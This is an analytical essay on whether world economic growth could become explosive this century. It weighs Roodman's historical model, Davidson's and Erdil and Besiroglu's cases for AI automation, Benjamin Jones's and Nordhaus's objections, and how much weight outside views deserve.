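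The choice of measure matters less for TFP. If TFP rises by the same amount each year while research effort grows, each researcher adds less to productivity, even in absolute terms. The parameter φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones, and the yearly addition to the level of technology, A, is proportional to research effort times A^φ. If effort rises tenfold while A triples and the yearly addition stays the same, 3^φ must equal one-tenth, so φ is about −2.1. Philippon suggests that φ is zero, but this holds only if research effort is constant. Philippon also accepts that additive growth does not solve the puzzle of falling research productivity.

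Bloom and colleagues' estimate of φ for the US economy since 1930 is also −2.1. They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to approximate the number of researchers. In Roodman's model the input to research is economic output, so he divided by consumer prices instead. Skilled wages rose faster than prices, so research effort grew more on his measure, and his estimate of φ was −3.

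Roodman argues that growth can still accelerate, because increasing returns to all the inputs together can outweigh diminishing returns to research. In his four-input model, a φ of −3 is far above the limit of −9, provided every input responds to output.

This answers the claim that falling research productivity rules out superexponential growth, but it does not show that such growth should be happening now. Population no longer rises with output, and without that link, a φ of −3 is low enough to stop growth from accelerating in the model. The low φ is therefore consistent with the US record of steady growth.

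### What a steady record can say about the next change

The leading economies provide good evidence against smooth acceleration at the technological frontier. A forecaster who expected US productivity to grow faster as it rose would have been wrong for most of the period since 1950. Without a new break in the trend, growth in these countries seems more likely to hold steady or decline than to accelerate.

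The record is a much weaker guide to whether a break will occur, because it contains so few breaks. Philippon puts the chance of one at between 0.5 and 1 percent a year, which implies a 31 to 52 percent chance by 2100. Even this range is too narrow, because if breaks arrive at random at a constant rate, three since 1600 are compatible with anything from about a 10 percent to an 80 percent chance of another by 2100. The 96 years without a break since 1930 do not suggest that breaks have stopped, because at a rate of 1 percent a year, 38 percent of gaps would be at least that long.

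Adding more countries provides little extra evidence. The 23 economies that Jones and colleagues studied use largely the same technologies, so a break in growth at the technological frontier would eventually reach most of them, which makes their records closer to one observation than to 23 independent ones.

The size of the next break is just as uncertain. If it matched the one in 1930, TFP would grow 4.4 percent a year at first, and output per person would grow about 6.6 percent once capital had caught up. That would be very fast, but far below the 30 percent that defines explosive growth. If the starting rate instead rose by the same factor as between the breaks of 1830 and 1930, output per person would grow about 31 percent a year. The same calculation with the slightly different figures in Philippon's 2022 version gives 19 percent.

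The only break in the US data shows that extrapolating from a steady trend can be badly wrong. In 1933, a forecaster who assumed that TFP would keep rising by the same amount each year, as it had for four decades, would have expected it to reach about 3.2 times its 1890 level by 2019. Assuming a constant growth rate of about 1 percent a year would have given 4.1 times. TFP reached about 8 times its 1890 level.

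## Forecasts from the specifics of this century

A steady trend can break without warning, so economists who take an inside view base their forecasts on what makes output grow and how that is likely to change. They have reached two very different forecasts. The conventional one is that world growth will slow to 2.5 percent a year or less. The other is that growth will pass 30 percent a year because machines will take over most human work.

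### The conventional forecast

World output can grow because there are more people, because the richest countries become more productive, or because poorer countries catch up with them. Population growth is coming to an end, and catch-up growth must fade as the gap narrows. Long-run growth would then depend on productivity growth in the richest countries, where income per person has grown about 2 percent a year since 1900.

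The United Nations expects world population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). Population growth would average 0.3 percent a year for the rest of the century, compared with about 1 percent in 2019. UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80 percent chance that the peak comes before 2100, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. Buchholz's *Global population growth is slowing* (2026) still used these projections in July 2026 and put the peak in 2084.

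The peak may come much sooner. A Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), describes an August 2026 paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author. Their model projects that population will peak at 9.0 billion in 2056. They estimate that world fertility may already have fallen below the level that keeps population constant, whereas IISD's *Global population to peak this century* puts it at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. If their projection is right, a shrinking population would reduce world growth throughout the second half of the century.

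The most systematic survey of experts on growth in output per person dates from 2018. Davidson (2021) uses it to represent mainstream opinion in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Christensen and colleagues asked experts from various fields, nominated by a panel of peers, to forecast average growth in world income per person up to 2100. The combined forecasts have a mean of 2.06 percent a year and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. Adding 0.3 percent for population growth gives growth in world output of about 2.4 percent a year, close to the conventional figure.

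Growth could well be slower than that. In the theory Davidson finds most convincing for the modern period, slower population growth eventually slows technological progress too. He therefore thinks growth is more likely to decline than to hold steady, unless AI changes this. In a shorter companion piece, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), he gives at least a 25 percent chance that by 2100 the world economy will be growing about 1.4 percent a year, doubling roughly every 50 years.

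### What the conventional methods assume

Davidson found three ways in which economists project world output to 2100, and all of them make explosive growth look practically impossible. Statistical forecasts assume that growth in each period equals a fixed long-run average plus a temporary deviation. Fitted to data since 1900, they give an average of about 2 percent with a standard deviation of 1 percent, so growth of 30 percent is more than 25 standard deviations away. Models that build output up from labour, capital and technology mostly assume that technology will keep growing at its recent rate. These two methods assume that the long-run growth rate of the richest countries will not change, so neither can be used to estimate how likely it is to change.

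The 2018 survey is better evidence, because experts can allow for a break in the trend. No expert thought average growth had even a 10 percent chance of exceeding 6 percent. But the organisers showed them growth data only for 1900 to 2000 and did not ask about extreme outcomes. The experts also rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

The question was also poorly suited to detecting whether experts thought a late explosion was possible. Growth of 2 percent a year for eighty years and then 30 percent a year for ten averages only 4.8 percent. An expert could have considered that path quite possible and still given an answer that didn't look unusual. The normal curve fitted to the responses puts the chance of an average that high below 1 percent, but the tail of such a curve depends more on its assumed shape than on the experts' answers.

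### Extrapolating from today's growth rate

Davidson compared these forecasts with Roodman's diffusion model, which returns almost at once to a trend of about 7 percent a year. To remove that jump, he built a "growth multiplier" model. It divides history into periods in which world output rose by a factor of 1.6 and calculates how much the growth rate changed between periods. To project the future, it starts from the recent growth rate, applies one of those past changes picked at random, and repeats the step for each later period. Recent changes are more likely to be picked. A change's weight falls by a tenth with each halving of output going back in time, so a change from 1820 counts about half as much as one from 2000.

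Historically, growth rose by about 40 percent on average each time output doubled. If growth starts at 3.5 percent and follows the same pattern, it passes 30 percent after output doubles seven times, which takes a little over 60 years. Random variation and the heavier weight on recent decades push Davidson's median somewhat later.

| Method | 10 percent chance of explosive growth by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
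|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's diffusion | 2034 | 2043 | 2065 |
| Growth multiplier model | 2036 | 2093 | never reached |
| 2018 expert survey | not by 2100 | not by 2100 | not by 2100 |

In the growth multiplier model, explosive growth has a 15 percent chance of never happening. Most of the delay of about 50 years comes from starting at the actual growth rate. The result depends on how strongly the model discounts the past. Reducing the weight by a fifth per halving, instead of a tenth, would delay the median by roughly another 15 to 35 years. Davidson considers the model somewhat too cautious because it treats every slowdown as permanent. But it also assumes that growth still rises with output as it did when population grew as the world got richer. That link has ended, and he did not correct for this.

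### Labour that output can buy

Davidson's case for explosive growth this century therefore relies on the development of AI robots that can do any job more cheaply than a person. If a company developed them, total labour would be the number of people plus the number of robots, and a richer economy could build more robots. Labour would again grow with output, as it did before birth rates fell, and the extra labour would in turn raise output.

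Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed the arguments for and against this scenario at the research group Epoch AI. They derived a condition for growth to accelerate. In the notation used for Roodman's four-input model, the strength of the feedback is

β + 1/(1 − φ)

Here β is the percentage by which output rises when the economy has 1 percent more of everything it can build, including AI workers. The other term, the contribution of research, equals 0.32 when φ is −2.1, as in American data, so growth accelerates if β is above 0.68. If doubling every factory and every worker doubles output, β is 1 and the feedback strength is 1.32. Even with Roodman's more pessimistic φ of −3, a β above 0.75 is enough. Falling research productivity is therefore a weak objection to accelerating growth once machines can do the research, though land or other inputs that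 nobody can build more of might limit β.

The condition says that growth will speed up, but not that it will soon reach 30 percent. For that, Erdil and Besiroglu used a second model with no technological progress at all, in which the economy simply invests in AI workers and ordinary capital. Growth settles above 30 percent a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. At a savings rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of the actual cost is also $15,000, from 2023 hardware prices and a guess that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

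The estimate only just meets the condition, and it leaves out several costs. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computation, an AI worker costs $150,000 and no possible savings rate is high enough. If machines wear out at 30 percent a year, which is realistic for computer chips, the required savings rate doubles to 40 percent. The estimate also leaves out the cost of a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a price of $100,000 for an industrial welding system, and if every AI worker needed one, people would have to save about 83 percent of output. But they also report that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, so it falls tenfold in about eight years. The calculation shows that 30 percent growth does not require exotic assumptions, but a change in any of these numbers could easily change the answer.

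### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson's headline figure is a chance of at least 10 percent that explosive growth occurs this century. He multiplies a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one-third that it then causes such growth. In an appendix, he gives his best guess as about 30 percent.

The calculation there starts with a "virtual worker", an AI system that can do anything a top professional could do remotely. Davidson puts the chance of one by 2080 at about 45 percent, leaving two decades for growth to build up. Most of the weight goes to a colleague's forecast of when enough computing power will be affordable, and the rest to a survey of AI researchers and a study of how long comparable technologies took. If the virtual worker arrives, he gives an 80 percent chance that the economy tends towards explosive growth and a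 75 percent chance that no unforeseen bottleneck prevents it:

0.45 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.27

He adds a 2 percent chance of explosive growth if such AI does not arrive, for example from a cause nobody has thought of. His full forecast is for growth in output per person, and its rounded figures add up to slightly more than 100 percent.

| Growth in world output per person before 2100 | Probability (percent) |
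|---|---|
| Above 30 percent a year for more than ten years | 30 |
| Above 5 percent for more than twenty years, but never explosive | 8 |
| 1.5 to 5 percent | 25 |
| Below 1.5 percent | 40 |

Davidson warns that on another day he might put the chance of explosive growth anywhere from 15 to 60 percent. The 45 percent is the input most likely to go out of date, since it relies on forecasts of AI progress made by 2021. Someone who now gives a virtual worker a 90 percent chance by 2080, but accepts his other numbers, should put explosive growth at about 54 percent. Conventional outcomes remain likely in his forecast mainly because the AI might not be developed, and much less because economic theory rules out its effects.

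### Tasks that hold back the rest

The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, reviewed Davidson's report and considered 30 percent growth very unlikely, mainly because of the Baumol effect. When an industry becomes very productive, its prices fall and it shrinks as a share of the economy, so total growth comes to depend on the industries that have improved least. In 2018 one farmer with a single combine harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours. Yet agriculture, once about half of American output, is now a couple of percent. Computing power per dollar has improved by more than 30 percent a year for decades without speeding up overall growth.

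How much this matters depends on how easily people can replace one kind of output with another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A value below 1 means that tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one limits the value of the rest. Suppose machines make most tasks practically free and leave a share f that only people can do. With ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, output rises by a factor of

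f^(1/ρ)

if workers stay in the remaining tasks they already do, and by

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

if the workers whom machines replace move into those tasks too. In the table, which applies these formulas from Erdil and Besiroglu, the first number in each cell assumes that workers stay and the second that they move.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 2/3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4 / 8 | 2 / 4 | 1.4 / 2.8 |
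| 75 percent | 16 / 64 | 4 / 16 | 2 / 8 |
| 90 percent | 100 / 1,000 | 10 / 100 | 3.2 / 32 |

Benjamin Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson replied that a standard value of σ gives a fourfold rise, as in the top left cell. If workers do not move, this formula gives a 50 percent gain when σ is about 0.37. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87, which support Davidson, but these are for substitution between capital and labour across the American economy. Substitution between, say, medical care and transport may be harder.

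Either way, automating half of all tasks could not sustain explosive growth for long. At 30 percent a year, output quadruples in a little over five years. A hundredfold rise would allow more than seventeen years of such growth, but in most of the table that rise requires automating at least 90 percent of tasks and having workers who can change jobs quickly. The dispute is therefore mainly about the last tenth of the work, such as care that patients want from a person or decisions the law reserves for people.

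The pace of automation matters as much as its extent. Suppose σ = 1/2, workers can move between tasks, and machines take over 1 percent of today's tasks every year. Automation then raises output by 2 percent in the first year, 4 percent at the halfway point, 23 percent in the year after 90 percent of tasks are automated, and more than 30 percent two years later. Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to answer the objection that automation will be slow, arguing that automating the final tasks removes the final bottlenecks. But if automation stops at 80 percent, the same arithmetic supports Benjamin Jones, because growth would peak at about 10 percent and then fall back.

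He also doubts that more machines would solve the remaining problems, even if AI could do every task. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them does not get anyone across town faster and may make traffic worse. Faster travel requires new inventions, and inventions need experiments, which take time even for an AI. An AI physicist that needed a bigger particle collider to test a theory would have to wait for it to be built. People whose skills or equipment would lose their value would also try to block the change.

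Davidson answered that very large gains are possible with existing technology. Some people already consume more than $1 million of goods and services a year, about 100 times the world average. If AI brought everyone to that level in 18 years, output per person would grow about 30 percent a year. Benjamin Jones objected that poor countries stay poor largely because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no argument that AI would fix these. Davidson also overlooked that some of what the rich buy is inherently scarce, such as land in the centre of a great city. He gave a stronger reply on politics, arguing that if one region allowed full automation and grew explosively, others would have to follow or become a negligible part of the world economy.

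By the end of the exchange, Benjamin Jones and Davidson were closer on how long such growth might last. Jones pointed out that a century of 30 percent annual growth would make people 250 billion times richer, but he found a single decade of it more plausible, and Davidson's forecast requires only a decade.

### Nordhaus's tests

If computers were about to transform growth, early signs should appear in economic statistics. William Nordhaus looked for them in the United States in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. He uses "Singularity" to mean a sharp acceleration in growth driven by computing and AI, not a date when output becomes infinite.

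The theory again depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. In one of his examples, people buy information, whose production improves quickly, and handicrafts, whose production hardly improves. Total growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending. If σ is below 1, information takes up a shrinking share of people's budgets as it gets cheaper, and total growth falls to the rate of handicrafts. If σ is above 1, spending shifts towards information and total growth rises.

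That shift can be very slow. The ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts grows each year by (σ − 1) times the gap between their productivity growth rates. If σ is 1.25 and productivity grows 10 percent a year in information and 1 percent in handicrafts, the ratio grows 2.25 percent a year. Information's share of spending would then take about 130 years to rise from 5 percent to half, while total growth rose from 1.5 to 5.5 percent a year. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a similar simulation of production by Nordhaus, also with σ at 1.25, in which capital's share of income slowly rises and growth accelerates even though innovation doesn't.

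An economy on such a path should show several signs. The table lists four of the tests for these signs and their results, as reported in Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*.

| Expected before a growth explosion | Found in US data |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Investment goods become cheaper relative to wages at an increasing pace | No |
| The capital stock rises rapidly relative to output | No |
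| Capital receives a growing share of income | Yes, but modestly |

According to Davidson, five of the seven tests in the final version, Nordhaus (2021), point away from explosive growth. The other two point weakly towards it, and extending their trends puts explosive growth around 2100. Three tests on the information technology sector alone are slightly more favourable to explosive growth, but still show no sign of it within a few decades. Nordhaus called the conclusion tentative.

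The data end around 2014, before any of the AI systems that current forecasts are about. Davidson took the results as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2040, but not in the second half of the century, because he did not know how much warning such statistics give. The automation example suggests they may give little. In that example, half of all tasks are automated before the yearly gain reaches 4 percent, and an economist in that year would find only a mild acceleration. The tests are good evidence against the gradual path that Nordhaus modelled, in which computers slowly come to dominate production, but much weaker evidence against a path on which growth stays moderate until machines can do nearly everything.

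### Erdil and Besiroglu's verdict

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections and rated how likely each was to prevent explosive growth if AI could do most or all human work. They rated five "unlikely": regulation, inputs that cannot grow quickly, slow automation, AI that is too unreliable to use without supervision, and statistics that fail to record the growth. They rated the other four, including the increasing difficulty of research and a preference for human-made goods, "very unlikely".

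On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu's closest historical case is Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports. From the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out both, along with blueprints, and the government eventually gave up the bans. The case shows how hard it is to stop a valuable technology from spreading abroad. It is weaker evidence on whether governments could restrict AI at home, where data centres are large and easy to find, though Erdil and Besiroglu expect cheaper training to make that harder too.

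Whether growth would be explosive under slow automation depends on how long the automation takes. A 10,000-fold rise in output is growth of about 12 percent a year if spread over 80 years, but 30 percent if spread over 35. They regard 30 to 40 years as the longest plausible gap between AI's first visible effect on the economy and full automation, so by their figures a rise of that size would only just qualify as explosive if automation took that long.

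Even if each of the nine objections is unlikely to succeed, the chance that at least one does can be high. If each "unlikely" objection had a 15 percent chance of succeeding and each "very unlikely" one 5 percent, and all were independent, the chance that none succeeded would be only 36 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent, because many of them depend on how good advanced AI is at solving problems. If it can find a way around one bottleneck, it can probably find a way around others. Overall, they judge that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if such AI arrives, and that any estimate below 20 percent is unreasonably low.

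This is close to Davidson's 60 percent for the same condition. Erdil and Besiroglu cite his 30 percent as though it were also conditional on advanced AI, which makes the two reviews look further apart than they are. In their introduction, however, they make a stronger claim than in their argument, giving about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100. If explosive growth has a one-half chance once the AI exists, those odds hold only if the AI is almost certain to arrive this century.

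## Weighing the historical record against the specifics

Roodman's historical model gives 2047 as the median date for world output to become infinite, while most economists expect growth of about 2 percent a year for the rest of the century. Comparing the two forecasts requires explaining what the model's prediction means, since no economy can produce infinite output.

### What a predicted infinity means

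Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted equations of this kind to population and economic data. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), they argue that such infinities never occur in nature but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", which they compare to a phase transition, such as water turning to steam. Roodman accepts this interpretation and adds a comparison with classical mechanics, which works well at everyday speeds but fails near the speed of light, where an effect it ignores becomes important. Similarly, the growth equation may describe the economy well up to some point, and the infinity shows only that such a point exists.

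We can't tell from this reading when the regime will change, or in which direction. The 1960 formula projected an infinite population, but population growth slowed instead. According to Rocha, this was close to von Foerster's larger point, that complex systems adapt and regulate themselves, so projections from their past eventually fail.

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, suggests interpreting the predicted infinity as the fastest growth possible before the economy reaches its limits. In AI Impacts' own fit, output becomes infinite about 200 years after growth reaches 1 percent a year. AI Impacts dismisses that outcome as impossible but takes the fit as a sign that large changes in the growth rate are consistent with history. This conclusion is weaker than Karnofsky's but easier to defend, because it does not require the equation to hold until just before output becomes infinite.

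### What the model leaves out

Roodman names three omissions from the equation that become serious as growth speeds up. One is delay, since new output in the equation raises growth everywhere at once, while real inventions take time to spread and factories take time to build. Ignoring these delays may matter little when the economy grows 1 percent a year, but it could make the equation very inaccurate at 1 percent an hour.

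With any fixed delay in output's effect on growth, output stays finite at every date. Suppose growth starts at 3 percent a year with a scale effect B of 0.55, and growth in each year depends on output at the start of that year. Growth then passes 30 percent after about 58 years, compared with 55 years without the delay. In year 61, when the original equation gives infinite output, the delayed economy is growing about 50 percent a year. If growth instead depends on output at the start of each decade, it passes 30 percent after 70 years. Explosive growth still arrives in both cases. Roodman likewise concludes that delays would leave output finite but possibly enormous.

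Roodman's model also omits people's freedom to change how much they consume and invest, and has them reinvest output by fixed rules. That may be harmless in an economy that settles into steady growth, but people in an exploding economy would have strong reasons to change their behaviour. High returns might lead them to invest more, which would speed up growth further. They might also decide they were rich enough and consume more of what they had.

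The remaining omission is the physical limit on energy. Production needs energy in a concentrated, usable form, and the earth receives a limited flow of it from the sun and from its own interior. Roodman credits the economists Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly with pressing this point. The limit doesn't appear in standard growth models because production in these models uses inputs without changing them. For example, a machine wears out at the same rate whether it runs all day or stands idle.

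### A simulated collapse

Roodman represented this limit by altering the simulation that had exploded around 1800. Natural resources had been a fixed input with an exponent of 0.1, which slowed growth but did not prevent the explosion. In the new version, the stock of resources renews itself by 0.1 percent a year, and each unit of output destroys 0.01 units of it. The stock therefore shrinks once annual output exceeds a tenth of the stock.

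For most of the simulated history, output is small, so resources accumulate, and the explosion begins about a thousand years earlier than before. Then the growing economy uses up resources much faster than they renew, and output falls to zero.

The exponent of 0.1 explains why growth can continue for so long while resources run down. If nine-tenths of the stock disappears, output is only 21 percent lower than it would otherwise be, and growth in the other inputs can easily offset the loss. Output falls by half only when 99.9 percent of the stock has gone, so production figures would give little warning of depletion.

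Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic, and it rests on numbers chosen for illustration. It keeps the damage per unit of output constant, although real societies can switch to cleaner energy or protect their water supplies. But the simulation shows that a model can reproduce the past acceleration without predicting infinite output, so the infinity in simpler versions is a poor reason to reject every model in which growth speeds up.

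Roodman concludes from this that the human economy is unstable. It might surge, or collapse through environmental damage, a pandemic, nuclear war or badly behaved AI. He thinks any realistic model of long-run development is unstable. This conclusion depends on the same feedback from output to growth that produces the infinity. If falling birth rates have weakened that feedback enough, the case for inherent instability is weaker too, although a war or pandemic could still cause a collapse.

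### Why present growth cannot last forever

Steady growth also leads to absurd results, though much later. Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, calculates that growth of 2 percent a year for 8,200 years would multiply the world economy by

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without moving faster than light. Each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. According to an analysis that Karnofsky cites, energy would limit growth sooner. If energy use grew 2.3 percent a year, people would need the sun's entire output within 1,400 years and the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500.

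Some readers objected that economic value can grow without using more material, since people might discover experiences they value far more than anything available now. Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* answers with a deliberately generous example. It supposes that there is one person for every atom in the galaxy, and that each of them lives through a year in which every second is worth as much to them as everything the world now produces in a year. Growth of 2 percent a year would reach that total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150, having counted ten times too many seconds in a year.) Karnofsky grants that this doesn't prove such long-lasting growth impossible, but asks why a trend that is two centuries old should last another hundred centuries.

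Growth at today's rate must therefore be temporary, and Karnofsky expects it to end in stagnation, explosion or collapse. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he describes the common reaction that we needn't worry yet about a limit thousands of years away. He replies by imagining an observer billions of years old, to whom the present rate of growth has only just begun.

The reaction is largely right about this century. If 2 percent growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, it would have about a 1.2 percent chance of ending in this one. The atom limit also does little to rule out an explosion. An economy growing 30 percent a year would take about 620 years to reach it. If energy use grew as fast as output, that economy would need all of the sun's power after about 120 years, and would reach the limits of the energy available on earth much sooner. These energy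 limits would cut an explosion short but might still allow a few decades of it.

Karnofsky's argument works better against the idea that steady growth is the natural state of an economy and that any departure from it needs special proof. Both equations fail if we extend them far enough.

### From projects to world history

Roodman supports the use of outside views with Kahneman and Tversky's work on judgment, Bent Flyvbjerg's 2006 application of the idea to project management, and Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's 2015 book on skilled forecasters, which extends it to current affairs. A project planner taking an outside view looks at how far comparable finished projects exceeded their budgets and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. If half of comparable railways cost at least 40 percent more than planned, an estimate that allows for no overrun is probably too low.

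The method works well here for reasons that mostly don't apply to the world economy. Railway planners can consult many finished projects, and one project's overrun only weakly predicts the next. They also know which bias to correct, because people tend to be too optimistic when planning their own projects. Forecasters of current affairs soon learn whether they were right, so they can adjust how much they rely on past cases.

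There is only one history of world output, and Roodman's model describes it with 36 uncertain figures. Nobody has made enough forecasts of century-long growth to learn how much weight such a history deserves. Models of steady acceleration have done poorly in the few tests available. The population formula was fairly accurate for about three decades and then failed. In every period since 1980, Roodman's fit has implied faster growth than occurred. Forecasters who assumed a steady trend have also been badly wrong, most clearly just before productivity growth jumped in the 1930s. In the discussion of Garfinkel's review, Roodman claims only that outside views reduce ignorance about the immediate future.

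The evidence from projects is a reason to look at the long record, but it does not show how much to trust that record. Roodman does not argue that the record should override other evidence. He thinks an outside view often helps informally, by making forecasters re-examine their assumptions. He also warns that assuming a complete break with the past may go beyond what the facts require. That is a fair warning in general, but one break is well documented. Population growth used to rise as the world produced more, and it no longer does.

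### Which history to count

An outside view depends on a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the present one. The same event belongs to many classes with different distributions of outcomes, which statisticians call the reference-class problem. The table shows how much the choice of class affects the estimated chance that a jump in growth comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution will happen by 2100. For Roodman's model, the table gives the chance of infinite output instead.

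| History | Method | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| World economy since 10,000 BCE | Two jumps in 12,000 years | About 1 percent |
| World economy since 10,000 BCE | Roodman's diffusion model | More than 90 percent |
| Hanson's economic growth modes | Two transitions in about 27 doublings of output | About 20 percent |
| Leading economies since 1820 | Growth varies around a fixed average | Practically zero |
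| Leading economies since 1820 | No such jump in 200 years, yearly chance unknown | About 27 percent |

The last figure comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible yearly chance as equally plausible. After n years without a jump, the chance of at least one in the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1) = 74 / (200 + 74 + 1) ≈ 0.27

The rule probably gives too high a figure here, because it ignores how rare such jumps were in earlier millennia. But it shows that 200 years without a jump are weak evidence about the next 74. Davidson makes the same point about the 120 years of steady growth since 1900. He argues that we don't understand what drives growth well enough for that record to rule out another increase.

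The choice of period explains only part of the disagreement. The world economy since 10,000 BCE gives a probability of 1 percent or more than 90 percent, depending on whether we count jumps per year or let growth depend on output. The record of the leading economies gives zero or 27 percent, depending on whether we assume their average growth rate can change. Hanson's three transitions also provide a forecast of the next jump's size.

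More than one model can be called an outside view, so the label doesn't settle which to use. Roodman remarked that his own model and Hanson's both qualify, and that a forecast based on colonies of bacteria might too, and he advised against taking the label too seriously. In principle, a forecaster should learn from all of them, weighting each by how well it explains the evidence.

The long record can even support a forecast of slower growth. According to a passage quoted in a discussion of *Hyperbolic growth*, the world economy has doubled about three times since 1965, while its growth rate has fallen from around 6 percent to 3.5 percent. The passage describes this as apparently unprecedented and as a hint that the period of fastest growth may already have passed.

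Roodman's series contains a partial precedent for the recent slowdown. Between 4000 and 1000 BCE, output also doubled almost three times while the growth rate fell from 0.072 to 0.064 percent a year. Over the next five centuries, the growth rate more than doubled, to 0.14 percent. The recent slowdown is steeper, and the ancient figures are partly guesswork, so this is weak evidence that growth will recover. But anyone who cites the ancient record as evidence that growth normally accelerates also has to accept that the acceleration included long pauses.

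### How far the record should move a forecast

Garfinkel gives the long record the least weight, arguing in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that we are largely ignorant about premodern growth. Over ten thousand years, societies differed in how they farmed, traded and governed themselves, and Garfinkel would be surprised if a model with one variable, random noise and a few constants could describe them all. The history therefore gives less reason to expect an explosion than people who rely on it suppose.

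Christiano places more trust in continuous acceleration, but his answer to whether the history implies another takeoff is "maybe, maybe not". He would give acceleration a significant chance during each doubling of output, and raise the chance of stagnation because growth has been slowing for decades. He argues that even this is a large change for anyone who assumes the future will resemble the recent past. It also leads him to reject the argument that this century can't be exceptional because most centuries aren't.

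The two positions have similar practical consequences. Christiano observed that if growth has many causes that nobody can predict, we should forecast that acceleration sometimes happens and might happen soon. Garfinkel agreed that complicated histories imply more ignorance, and thought ignorance might well be the correct view. Such ignorance removes one reason to expect an explosion, but it doesn't justify confidence in steady growth.

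Cold Takes also finds that it matters only modestly whether growth accelerated continuously or moved through separate growth modes. Both histories weaken the claim that predicting a break from constant growth requires exceptionally strong proof. If the past showed no pattern of acceleration, the economic theory of what advanced AI could do would lose some support, but its reasoning would not change.

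Christiano's position is the best supported of these. The long record is too uncertain to give a reliable probability of explosive growth, but it does show that the growth rate can change by a large factor. A forecaster therefore can't rule out another such change merely because recent growth has been steady. Estimating its probability then depends mostly on evidence about this century, such as whether machines will be able to do most human jobs.

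### A mixture of two forecasts

Roodman describes his view as one of black swans, rare events with very large effects. He argues that mixing even a little of the diffusion model into a conventional forecast changes the extremes of the forecast far more than the middle.

To see how, suppose that a forecaster in 2019 gave the diffusion model a weight of 10 percent and steady growth a weight of 90 percent. Steady growth here means an average of 3 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point to allow for uncertainty about that average. The diffusion model gives even odds of an explosion by 2047, and steady growth gives essentially none, so the combined chance is

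0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.05

or 5 percent. The table compares forecasts of GWP in 2047, using Roodman's published estimates for the diffusion model. For comparison, GWP in 2019 was $73.6 trillion.

| Percentile | Steady growth alone (trillions of 1990 dollars) | Mixture (trillions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 119 | 121 |
| 50th | 168 | 175 |
| 90th | 238 | about 340 |
| Above the 95th | more than 263 | infinite |

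The diffusion model raises the median by only about 4 percent, so it hardly changes a single best guess, but it matters much more for planning around unlikely outcomes.

The 5 percent estimate depends on the 10 percent weight, which is an assumption. A weight of 1 percent would give a 0.5 percent chance of an explosion, and a weight of 50 percent would give 25 percent. New evidence should also change the weight. If output grew 3.5 percent a year from 2019 to 2026, which is a generous assumption, that result was roughly five times as probable under steady growth as under the diffusion model, so the weight should fall from 10 percent to about 2 percent. Slow growth has also pushed back the model's explosion date, so the chance of an explosion by 2047 drops to about half a percent.

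This revision is mainly evidence against the immediate jump in growth that Roodman's equation implies. It is much weaker evidence against growth accelerating later from its present rate. A forecaster who gave the model some weight mainly to allow for later acceleration should replace it with a better model, but need not become nearly certain that growth will be steady.

### Why an infinite average is a poor guide to decisions

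The mixture also has an infinite expected value. Expected output is the sum of each possible level multiplied by its probability, so a 5 percent chance of infinite output makes the total infinite, however modest the other outcomes are. A one-in-a-billion chance does too, which makes the expected value the same whether the possibility is serious or negligible.

Expected output is also no help in telling near dates from distant ones. With its parameters at their estimated values, the diffusion model gives a chance of less than one in 10²⁰⁰ that output would become infinite within a year of 2019. That chance is too small to plan for, but it is enough to make expected output for 2020 infinite.

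The infinity comes from the part of the model that physical limits rule out. Suppose those limits capped output at a thousand times its 2019 level, and the economy reached the cap in every explosion. A 5 percent chance of explosion would then add 50 times the 2019 level to expected output, or 50,000 times if the cap were a million times that level. Expected output therefore depends almost entirely on the cap, and the historical figures contain no information about it.

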